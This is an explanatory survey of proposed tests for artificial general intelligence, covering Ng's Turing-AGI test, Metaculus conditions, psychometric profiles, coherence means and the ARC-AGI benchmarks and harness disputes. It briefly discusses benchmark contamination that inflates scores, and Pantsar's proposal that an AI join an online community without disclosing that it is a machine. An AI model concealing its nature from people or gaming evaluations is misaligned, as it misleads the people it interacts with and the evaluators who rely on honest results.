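Human help is harder to remove. Someone has to open a bank account, sign the contract with the factory and accept responsibility if the product catches fire. Suppose a company announces that its agent has made the million, but ten employees answered customers' calls and a lawyer settled a dispute with the supplier. The tester needs a record of every human intervention and ideally a control, such as a run in which a simple rule-based program replaces the agent and has the same employees and lawyer. If the business does nearly as well, the agent contributed little.

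### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI companies, proposed a test at the start of 2026 that avoids most of these drawbacks (Ng, 2026, *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*). The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

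Ng keeps what he considers the most valuable part of Turing's design, a judge who can ask for anything. Developers know what is in most benchmarks before they build a model, and even if they don't train on the questions directly, they tend to adjust the model until it scores well. They can't do this for a job the judge has kept secret. The training period also lets the judge see whether the machine improves when somebody corrects it, which a single exam can't show.

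Ng's description doesn't specify how many jobs a machine has to do. A system that can do 60% of remote jobs as well as a professional has a 60% chance of passing if the judge picks one job at random, which would be a generous standard for general intelligence. If the judge picks five unrelated jobs and requires success in all of them, the system's chance falls to about 8%, but hardly any human professional would pass that version either.

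Ng wants the test partly to reduce hype. He thinks companies lower the standard for AGI so they can claim to be close to it, which misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments. If a competition were held and every system failed, he would consider that a good outcome. He is also confident that a machine that passed would be extremely valuable. That seems right even if it passed on only one job, since a machine that can learn call-centre work in two days is worth a lot of money.

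### Joining a community unannounced

Pantsar objects to the Turing test because it rewards deception, and he doesn't see why intelligence should require that. Some birds pretend to be injured to draw predators away from a nest, which biologists usually consider instinct. In his community-based intelligence test, an AI system joins an existing online community, such as a group of mathematicians, and takes part in its ordinary work without anyone telling the members it is a machine. After enough interaction, which for mathematicians might mean a couple of years of writing and discussing papers, the tester finds out whether the members noticed that a colleague was a machine.

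Pantsar gives more than one way to score the result. If the machine joined alongside several new human members, the others could try to pick it out. If it was the only newcomer, they could rate the intelligence of various members, and the machine would pass if they didn't rate it below the rest. A pass would show intelligence in the community's field, but Pantsar doesn't claim it would show general intelligence.

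The organisers still have to hide what the system is, for instance with a human-sounding name and email address. Pantsar accepts this because the system itself would be trying to prove theorems, not to seem human. It wouldn't lie if a member asked whether it was a computer. He thinks that anyone who asked would already be suspicious, so the machine would have failed by then. That reasoning made more sense when few people expected to meet a chatbot online. Members of many forums now routinely accuse one another of using AI, so a system could fail because of a question that people also ask humans.

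An unintelligent program could pass the test in an undemanding community. In a hobby forum where most posts are short and friendly, a bot that congratulates people on their model trains might go unnoticed for years. Pantsar replies that communities have an interest in removing incompetent members, which is true of research mathematicians but less so of hobbyists. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing who wrote it, so there is less need to hide the machine's identity from them. Hiding it is most useful where quality is a matter of opinion and prejudice could affect the verdict, but bad contributions are also harder to detect there.

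When Pantsar published the proposal, there were no plans to carry it out. He acknowledges that giving a machine a human-like online identity raises ethical problems, and that the machine could damage the community if nobody recognises it as a machine.

### Metaculus's lists of conditions

Another approach is to require one system to pass several tests. A specialised program may pass any single test, but it's less likely to pass four unrelated ones. Metaculus has two well-known questions of this kind, and journalists often quote their forecasts as dates for the arrival of AGI.

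An early version of the easier question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four conditions. The current version calls such a system "weakly general". In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick claimed that AI had met three of the four conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Condition | Mollick's assessment |
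|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | met by GPT-4.5 |
| Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge | met by GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | met by GPT-4 |
| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | not met |

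Mollick's count is generous because it credits three different models, whereas the question requires a single system, integrated enough to explain its answers and describe what it is doing in the game. A single newer model could probably meet the first three conditions. But a model trained on much of the internet may well have seen more than ten SAT exams, which would disqualify its score. The list also retains a weak test in the Winograd condition, since language models had reached 90% on the original schemas before Metaculus opened the current question in January 2020.

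In 2023, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argued that the Turing test would be the hardest condition to meet, because it is the only one with an opponent who is trying to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, the condition based on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s, has gone unmet for longer. The game gives very few rewards, so a program that learns by trial and error gets little guidance, and the 100-hour limit rules out learning through sheer repetition. The game is therefore more like the puzzles that researchers design to require new learning than like an exam.

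The harder question, listed on another site as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also has four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose it. It must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, answer expert-level questions across many academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems. The two written conditions resemble exams that language models already do well on. The longest Turing test that Jones and Bergen's models passed lasted 15 minutes, and assembling the model car requires a dexterous robot.

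Neither question had been settled by October 2026. The median forecasts had moved considerably within a year:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July and October 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier and the one for general AI about two years earlier. Forecasters remained uncertain about general AI, with the middle half of Metaculus's October forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. In early 2020, the median for weakly general AI was 2050. It later moved to October 2042 and then to January 2026, The Decoder reported, but no system had met the question's criteria by the end of that month.

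Because a system has to meet every condition, each median is in effect a forecast of when the last condition will be met. If Mollick is right, the date for weakly general AI depends mostly on when somebody gets a general system to learn *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly and announces it. A company with a system that does most office work might have no commercial reason to try.

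## Comparing a machine's range of abilities with people's

The four conditions in each Metaculus question are varied, but no theory of intelligence justifies choosing those four over others. Psychologists choose their tests more systematically. They divide cognition into abilities such as memory and reasoning, test many people on each one, and compare each person's results with everyone else's. This psychometric approach produces a profile, which might show that someone has an excellent vocabulary but a poor memory for faces. Two teams have recently adapted the approach to machines.

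### How test scores reveal separate abilities

Psychologists use factor analysis to decide how many abilities to distinguish. It starts from correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores go together (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people who know many words also tend to know many facts, a single unobserved ability, called a factor, may explain both.

Suppose 1,000 people take two verbal tests, vocabulary and general knowledge, and two spatial tests, in which they imagine rotating shapes and folding paper. The verbal tests correlate at 0.72 and the spatial tests at 0.56, but vocabulary and rotation correlate at only 0.36. Two factors, one verbal and one spatial, can explain these correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with its own factor, and two tests that share a factor should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of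 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.8 for general knowledge give 0.72, and loadings of 0.8 for rotation and 0.7 for folding give 0.56. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, vocabulary and rotation should correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is 0.36.

The verbal and spatial factors are correlated, so there may be a more general factor behind both, which psychologists call g, for general intelligence. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, uses this idea to arrange human abilities in three levels. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes these levels as g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The theory combines a century of factor analyses, including those Carroll surveyed in a 1993 book, and nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

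Factor analysis can only find abilities in which people differ. Every healthy adult knows that a cup still exists after someone puts a box over it. Everyone would get full marks on a test of this, so the scores couldn't correlate with anything and factor analysis wouldn't detect the ability. A machine might lack this kind of ability, and a list of abilities based on differences between people could leave it out.

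### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the theory into a test for machines. Its 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in cognitive tasks. The test leaves out physical skills and covers ten domains, mostly taken from the theory's broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% is an AGI.

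| Domain | Examples of what a tester asks for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | finding the typing errors in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | word problems, competition algebra, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | logic puzzles; completing a pattern of shapes | 0% | 7% |
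| Working memory | reversing a short list; answering questions about a film just watched | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | summarising the draft novel the user showed it yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | saying which flat shape folds into a given cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a talk; saying whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
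| Speed | copying out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4, released in 2023. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and thirteen came from reasoning and mathematics. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. A language model can use whatever is in its current prompt, but the numbers that make it up normally stay fixed after training. If a user explains the office filing system on Monday and starts a new conversation on Tuesday, the model has to learn the system again.

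Developers can get around this by putting old conversations and documents back into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another and hides it. They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and won't be enough for work where relevant information accumulates over weeks.

Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One question asks for the key strategy of Napoleon's South African campaign, and the right answer is that Napoleon never fought a campaign there.

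Theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and predict what they will do, is part of on-the-spot reasoning. It counts for only 2% of the total, so a machine could fail all of it and still score 98%. In a sample question, Mary takes a can of crisps from a supermarket shelf and walks to the till. The crisps are mouldy, and the tester asks whether Mary is likely to know. GPT-4 got neither of the two points for theory of mind, and GPT-5 got both. Some other social abilities are tested in other domains. Recognising facial expressions, for example, is part of visual processing.

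A model can get a zero in the table and still have some of the ability being tested, because many of the tests have a pass mark. To earn the two points for theory of mind, a model must reach human-level accuracy on two benchmarks, 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other, so a model that scores 85% on both gets nothing. The pattern puzzles, which are based on an intelligence test called Raven's Progressive Matrices, also have thresholds. A model that scores below the human median gets no points, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets half, and one at the 90th percentile or above gets all of them.

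Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the test, which is more than a college degree requires. GPT-5's 57% therefore doesn't mean that it is 57% of the way from nothing to an ordinary adult. A good lawyer who has forgotten all her calculus and is slightly better than average at pattern puzzles would lose four points on those two subjects alone. The published table gives scores only for the two models, so it doesn't show how an ordinary adult would do. If a typical graduate scored 80%, GPT-5 would be much closer to human level than its total suggests.

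The score is also inexact. The paper describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best material available and others can make their own estimates. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two careful testers may disagree by several points.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project site still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals don't show how much the models of 2026 have improved. Remarks by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggest that the gap in memory storage hadn't closed by February 2026. He said that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world", as quoted in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

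### What an average hides

If domain scores are added into a total, a system with no memory can make up for it by scoring well in other domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Other kinds of average penalise an uneven profile more. The generalised mean covers many of them in one formula:

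M_p = ((1/n) Σ x_i^p)^(1/p)

Here x_i is the score in domain i, n is the number of domains, and p determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. When p is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls further, it approaches the lowest score.

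A system that scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 90 + 0)/10, or 81, which looks like a good result. Its geometric mean is 0, because a single zero score makes the product of all the scores zero. The table also shows what happens if the system improves slightly in its worst domain.

| Type of mean | Tenth domain at 0 | Tenth domain at 1 | Tenth domain at 10 |
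|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 81 | 81.1 | 82 |
| p = 0.5 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 78.4 |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0 | 57.4 | 72.2 |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0 | 9.1 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean barely reflects the weakness, while the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 57 when the system gains a single point. Neither seems to describe the change well.

Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this coherence measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58% instead of 57%.) Improving the weakest ability raises the coherence score sharply. If GPT-5's memory storage score went from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%.

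The figure of 24% depends heavily on how the formula treats zeros. GPT-5's zero for memory storage should make its geometric mean zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the formula replaces any zero with one millionth, an arbitrary number, to keep the calculation from breaking down. With a minimum of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% and its coherence score about 36%. A minimum of 1% is at least as defensible, since a zero on this test may just mean that a model fell short of the pass mark.

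Fourati also argues that the coherence scores agree better with hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the coherence score of 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. But percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. If Fourati had picked an easier benchmark, the arithmetic mean would have looked more accurate.

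A person with one severe deficit would fail too. A blind mathematician who got no points for visual processing and full marks for everything else would have an arithmetic mean of 90%, but a geometric mean of zero (25% with Fourati's substitution) and a coherence score of about 38%. (In reality she would lose points in other domains as well, since part of the working memory test uses pictures.) Somebody who could no longer form new memories after a brain injury, but reasoned and spoke as well as before, would get a similar result. Nobody would conclude that either of them lacks general intelligence.

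It is fair to use the measure to test whether a machine has the full range of abilities of a typical adult, which these two people don't have. But a low score then shows a gap in that range and is little evidence of how intelligent the system is. It also matters which domain is missing, yet every one of these averages treats a system that can't hear the same as one that can't reason. The first can still do most office work by reading, while the second would struggle with nearly all of it.

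The total also depends on how the test divides abilities into domains. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics are three of the ten domains, and GPT-5 scored 29 out of 30 points across them. If the test combined these three into one domain of academic skills and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would fall from 57% to 47%.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

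Burnell and colleagues proposed a different set of ten abilities, which they call faculties, in March 2026. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing text, speech and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about one's own thinking and monitoring it
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. Knowledge of history or physics is only one part of memory here, so a model benefits less from training on a lot of text than it does under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

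Social cognition has a much larger place, as one of the ten faculties. It includes reading expressions and tone of voice, theory of mind, and the social skills of cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. Burnell and colleagues note that one could regard deception and persuasion as harmful capabilities.

Their procedure has three steps. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. They should keep these tasks private ("held out") so that no developer can train a model on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions but badly when it has to write the answer itself.

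In the second step, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons of this kind.

The third step is to find the system's percentile among these people for each faculty. A system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten does at least as well as half the sample in each one. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, since no sample contains the full range of human ability.

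Percentiles compare the machine directly with people, which a total of 57% doesn't, but they require a lot of data. In a sample of 200, only two people are above the 99th percentile, so one unusually good participant could noticeably change the standard. Errors also add up across faculties. Suppose a system is slightly better than the median person in all ten faculties, and each measurement has a 90% chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the system will score above the median in all ten only about 35% of the time.

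Some of the error comes from the system itself, which may give different answers to a repeated question. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark for this problem. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time.

This framework also involves averaging. Burnell and colleagues don't combine the ten faculties into one number, but they need a score for each faculty. A system that negotiates brilliantly but can't read facial expressions might get a middling score for social cognition, which would describe neither ability. They suggest more sophisticated statistics than a simple average, such as models that account for the difficulty of each question, but someone must still decide how much each ability counts.

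The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. To score a real one, testers would first need good private tests, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests available for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore ran a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, from 17 March to 16 April 2026, in which Burnell and colleagues invited the public to design benchmarks for those four faculties and for executive functions. The $200,000 in prizes included $10,000 for each of the two best entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

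The competition produced new benchmarks, including an "Optimizer Benchmark" for executive functions that its creator describes in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), but their quality is much less clear. Google DeepMind had promised to announce the results on 1 June. *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), an automated news summary from July, mentions one $25,000 prize and complaints about the quality of the entries. It is poor evidence because it describes the winner as an AI model, when the prizes were for benchmarks. Winning benchmarks would complete only part of the first step, and someone would still have to give them to a representative sample of people.

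### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychological tests, like medical exams, are weaker evidence of broader ability in machines than in people. People who do well on pattern puzzles also tend to learn quickly and solve other unfamiliar problems, but a machine with the same score may be able to do only the puzzles.

One question in the reading test is how many times the letter "r" appears in "raspberry". An adult who couldn't answer would probably have trouble reading at all. GPT-4 got two of the three points for reading comprehension but none for this kind of question, because a language model receives text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. It can follow a paragraph without direct access to the spelling of the words.

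A machine can also pass a test without using the ability that people need for it. Testers measure working memory by giving someone a short list, such as "dog, 7, apple, 3, chair", and asking them to repeat it. People find this hard when the list gets long, because they have to keep it in mind. A language model still has the list in its prompt when it answers, like a person who is allowed to look at the page. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text.

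Some evidence suggests that abilities are correlated in machines too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies by Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many capabilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computation used to train them. But a common cause can produce a correlation between different things. Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. Larger models may likewise be better at both algebra and history without a single ability underlying both.

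Hendrycks and colleagues accept that correlations found in people may not hold for machines, so they give every domain the same weight, even though reasoning on unfamiliar problems predicts people's other scores especially well. They treat the pattern puzzles as a direct measure of the ability to find abstract rules, and don't claim that the result indicates a system's overall intelligence. This answers part of the objection, but if a good score on one task no longer implies good scores on others, testers have to examine many more tasks to establish that a machine has broad ability.

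The objection is harder for Fourati to answer. The coherence-based measure relies partly on evidence that human abilities depend on one another, so that a weak working memory, for example, limits reasoning. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which suggests that a severe weakness in one domain needn't hold a machine back in another. Fourati also argues, without relying on psychology, that a complex system can fail because of its worst component, as a car with an excellent engine and no brakes does. This is true of any job that requires the missing ability, but many jobs don't require it.

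Burnell and colleagues reply instead that they want to know what a system can accomplish, however it does so, and they think it likely that some parts of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines. A list of human abilities may still be the right list for deciding whether a machine can do what people do, even if it describes poorly how the machine works. For example, a shop that wants to replace a cashier with a machine needs a list of the tasks cashiers do, and can judge the machine by that list without knowing how the machine does them.

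This reply works when the test includes the task that matters, but less well when the test is a substitute for something else. Repeating a list of words has little value in itself. Psychologists use it because it indicates how much information a person can keep track of while working. To find out whether it indicates the same thing in a machine, testers can change the format, for instance by asking the machine to track several customers' orders as the customers revise them. If the machine does well only on the original list, the result shows that it can copy text, but not that it can keep track of information while working.

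Researchers can also check whether the scores predict performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated social situations, but say studies still have to establish these links. Such a study could give twenty models the planning tests and then have each run the same month-long project. If models with higher planning scores did better on the project, even among models of similar size, the tests would be measuring something useful in machines, though not necessarily the ability they measure in people.

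## Learning unfamiliar tasks as the measure of intelligence

A machine may score well on a test of ability because its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that this is a problem for every test of skill, because developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The paper proposes instead measuring how efficiently a system gains new skills. Chollet treats learning as the whole of intelligence, whereas Google DeepMind's scheme treats it as one of ten faculties.

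Playing chess well or passing a medical exam is weaker evidence of wider ability in a machine than in a person. People have to learn chess for themselves, whereas the intelligence behind a chess program came from its programmers. Some AI researchers complain that whenever a computer masters a task, critics decide that it never required thinking. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the program with the process that produced it. In his view, the only skill that shows a machine is intelligent is the skill of learning a broad range of new tasks.

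François Chollet's measure starts with a scope, the range of tasks on which testers want to compare systems. For each task, it considers the system's priors (what it knew about the task at the start), its experience (how much it practised) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered). A system's intelligence is roughly the generalisation difficulty of each task it masters, divided by the sum of its priors and experience for that task, averaged over the scope.

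Suppose two programs learn a new board game equally well. The difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both start with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge. Each program's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its starting knowledge and its practice. The program that needs 0.2 units of practice scores 0.6/0.3, or 2, while the one that needs 5.9 units scores 0.6/6, or 0.1. A program that has already practised every position in the test scores zero however well it plays, because it has nothing left to generalise.

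*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. For example, an elderly judge may be slow to learn a new card game and still reason very well about the law.

### A grid puzzle

Nobody can calculate Chollet's quantities exactly for a real system, so he designed a test that tries to control them. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In this simple puzzle of the same kind, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

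```
Example 1
. . . . .        . . . . .
. R R R .        . R R R .
. R . R .   →    . R Y R .
. R R R .        . R R R .
. . . . .        . . . . .
```

Example 2
. . . . . . .        . . . . . . .
B B B . G . G        B B B . G . G
B . B . G . G   →    B Y B . G . G
B B B . G G G        B B B . G G G

Test
. . . . . . . .
G G G G . R . R
G . . G . R . R   →    ?
G G G G . R R R
```

After the first example, the rule might be to paint the middle cell of the grid yellow. The second example rules that out, because the yellow cell is off to one side. It also rules out filling every gap between two cells of the same colour, because the green cup stays empty. The simplest remaining rule is to fill closed outlines, so the answer has two yellow cells inside the green rectangle and leaves the red cup unchanged.

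The examples also fit the rule "fill red and blue shapes but not green ones", which gives the wrong answer. People prefer the other rule because the idea of being inside something comes naturally to them. Chollet built the puzzles on such ideas, which psychologists call core knowledge. They include simple notions of shape and the idea that objects hold together. The puzzles require no language or schooling, so a machine trained on the whole internet should have little advantage over a child. Each puzzle is different so that memorised answers won't help.

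### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

Programs did poorly on the test for several years. In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. During a 2024 competition, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on a set of puzzles kept off the internet. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet as calling this "a genuine breakthrough", but questions whether the result shows that o3 is intelligent or that the puzzles are a poor measure of intelligence.

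In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles have the same format as the earlier ones, but they may require several rules in sequence or give a shape a symbolic meaning. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the earlier puzzles. The Foundation tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve them all.

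The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Spending accounted for some of the differences in score between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that in late 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, while a system that repeatedly revised the answers of Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle.

Small systems caught up later. In the Foundation's 2026 competition, four teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. The best entry a year earlier had scored 24%.

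Developers may have achieved some of this progress in the way Chollet described, by training models on large numbers of similar puzzles. A model can generate puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning. After millions of these, the puzzles in a private test set are no longer unfamiliar. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this has happened with leading models, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning record in which Google's Gemini 3 used the correct ARC colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

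That record shows that the model had learned from ARC material, which is unsurprising because many of the puzzles are public. It doesn't show how many of the model's correct answers depended on that training. Even so, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 is now weaker evidence of efficient learning than it would have been in 2019.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a square moves, discover that it can't pass through a wall, and guess that it has to reach another object. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has several levels, in which the player has to combine what they have learned so far.

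The Foundation tried to prevent the games from being solved by luck or memory instead of learning. It rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different, it looked at whether a program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and they are easier than the private ones.

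Ten members of the public attempted each candidate game, and the Foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each game, and a group in which every person solved only one game in five could meet this condition. (For many games, six or more people succeeded.)

A machine's score depends on how many actions it takes. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. The scorer divides this number by the machine's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A machine gets a small bonus for beating the baseline, but it can't score more than 100% on any game.

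Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A machine that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as people on every level scores 25%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a machine solved 60% of the games.

Most people would score well below 100% under this rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a motive to make the human standard look lower, but the scoring rule makes the figure plausible.

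### The model or the system around it

At the March 2026 release, the best model scored 0.50% by the scoring in the Foundation's April revision of its paper. Scores on the private games then rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | not tested |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not tested |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
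| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

(The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the Foundation's results.)

GPT-6 Astra has two scores from the same day because the Foundation ran it with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down any information it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer.

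The Foundation originally refused to count scores achieved with harnesses, because people can put their own solutions into them. In one test, a harness designed by researchers who had seen a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game. On a different game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% score indicates how well the researchers' strategy suited one kind of game, but it is very little evidence that the model could learn an unfamiliar one.

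OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official test software was also distorting the results. A model writes out private reasoning before each move, and the software then deleted it. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long record instead of dropping its oldest messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

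ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning effort setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 34 points higher than its best result under the Standard harness. Much of the difficulty under the Standard harness evidently came from having to keep useful notes, which is a real skill but a different one from working out how a game behaves.

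The human testers kept their memories from one move to the next. A person who forgot every plan after each move and had only brief notes would play much worse. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people, provided it contains no hints about the games. General features such as summarising don't give such hints. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It now publishes both scores.

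The difference in harnesses does not fully explain Astra's improvement over Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. With memory features similar to the adapter's, Sol had scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

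### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3, or reached the top of its scale. This is true with the adapter but not with the Standard harness. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, called the result a milestone.

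However, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, have fixed goals and always respond the same way to the same action, whereas a new employee has to deal with vague instructions and customers who change their minds. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

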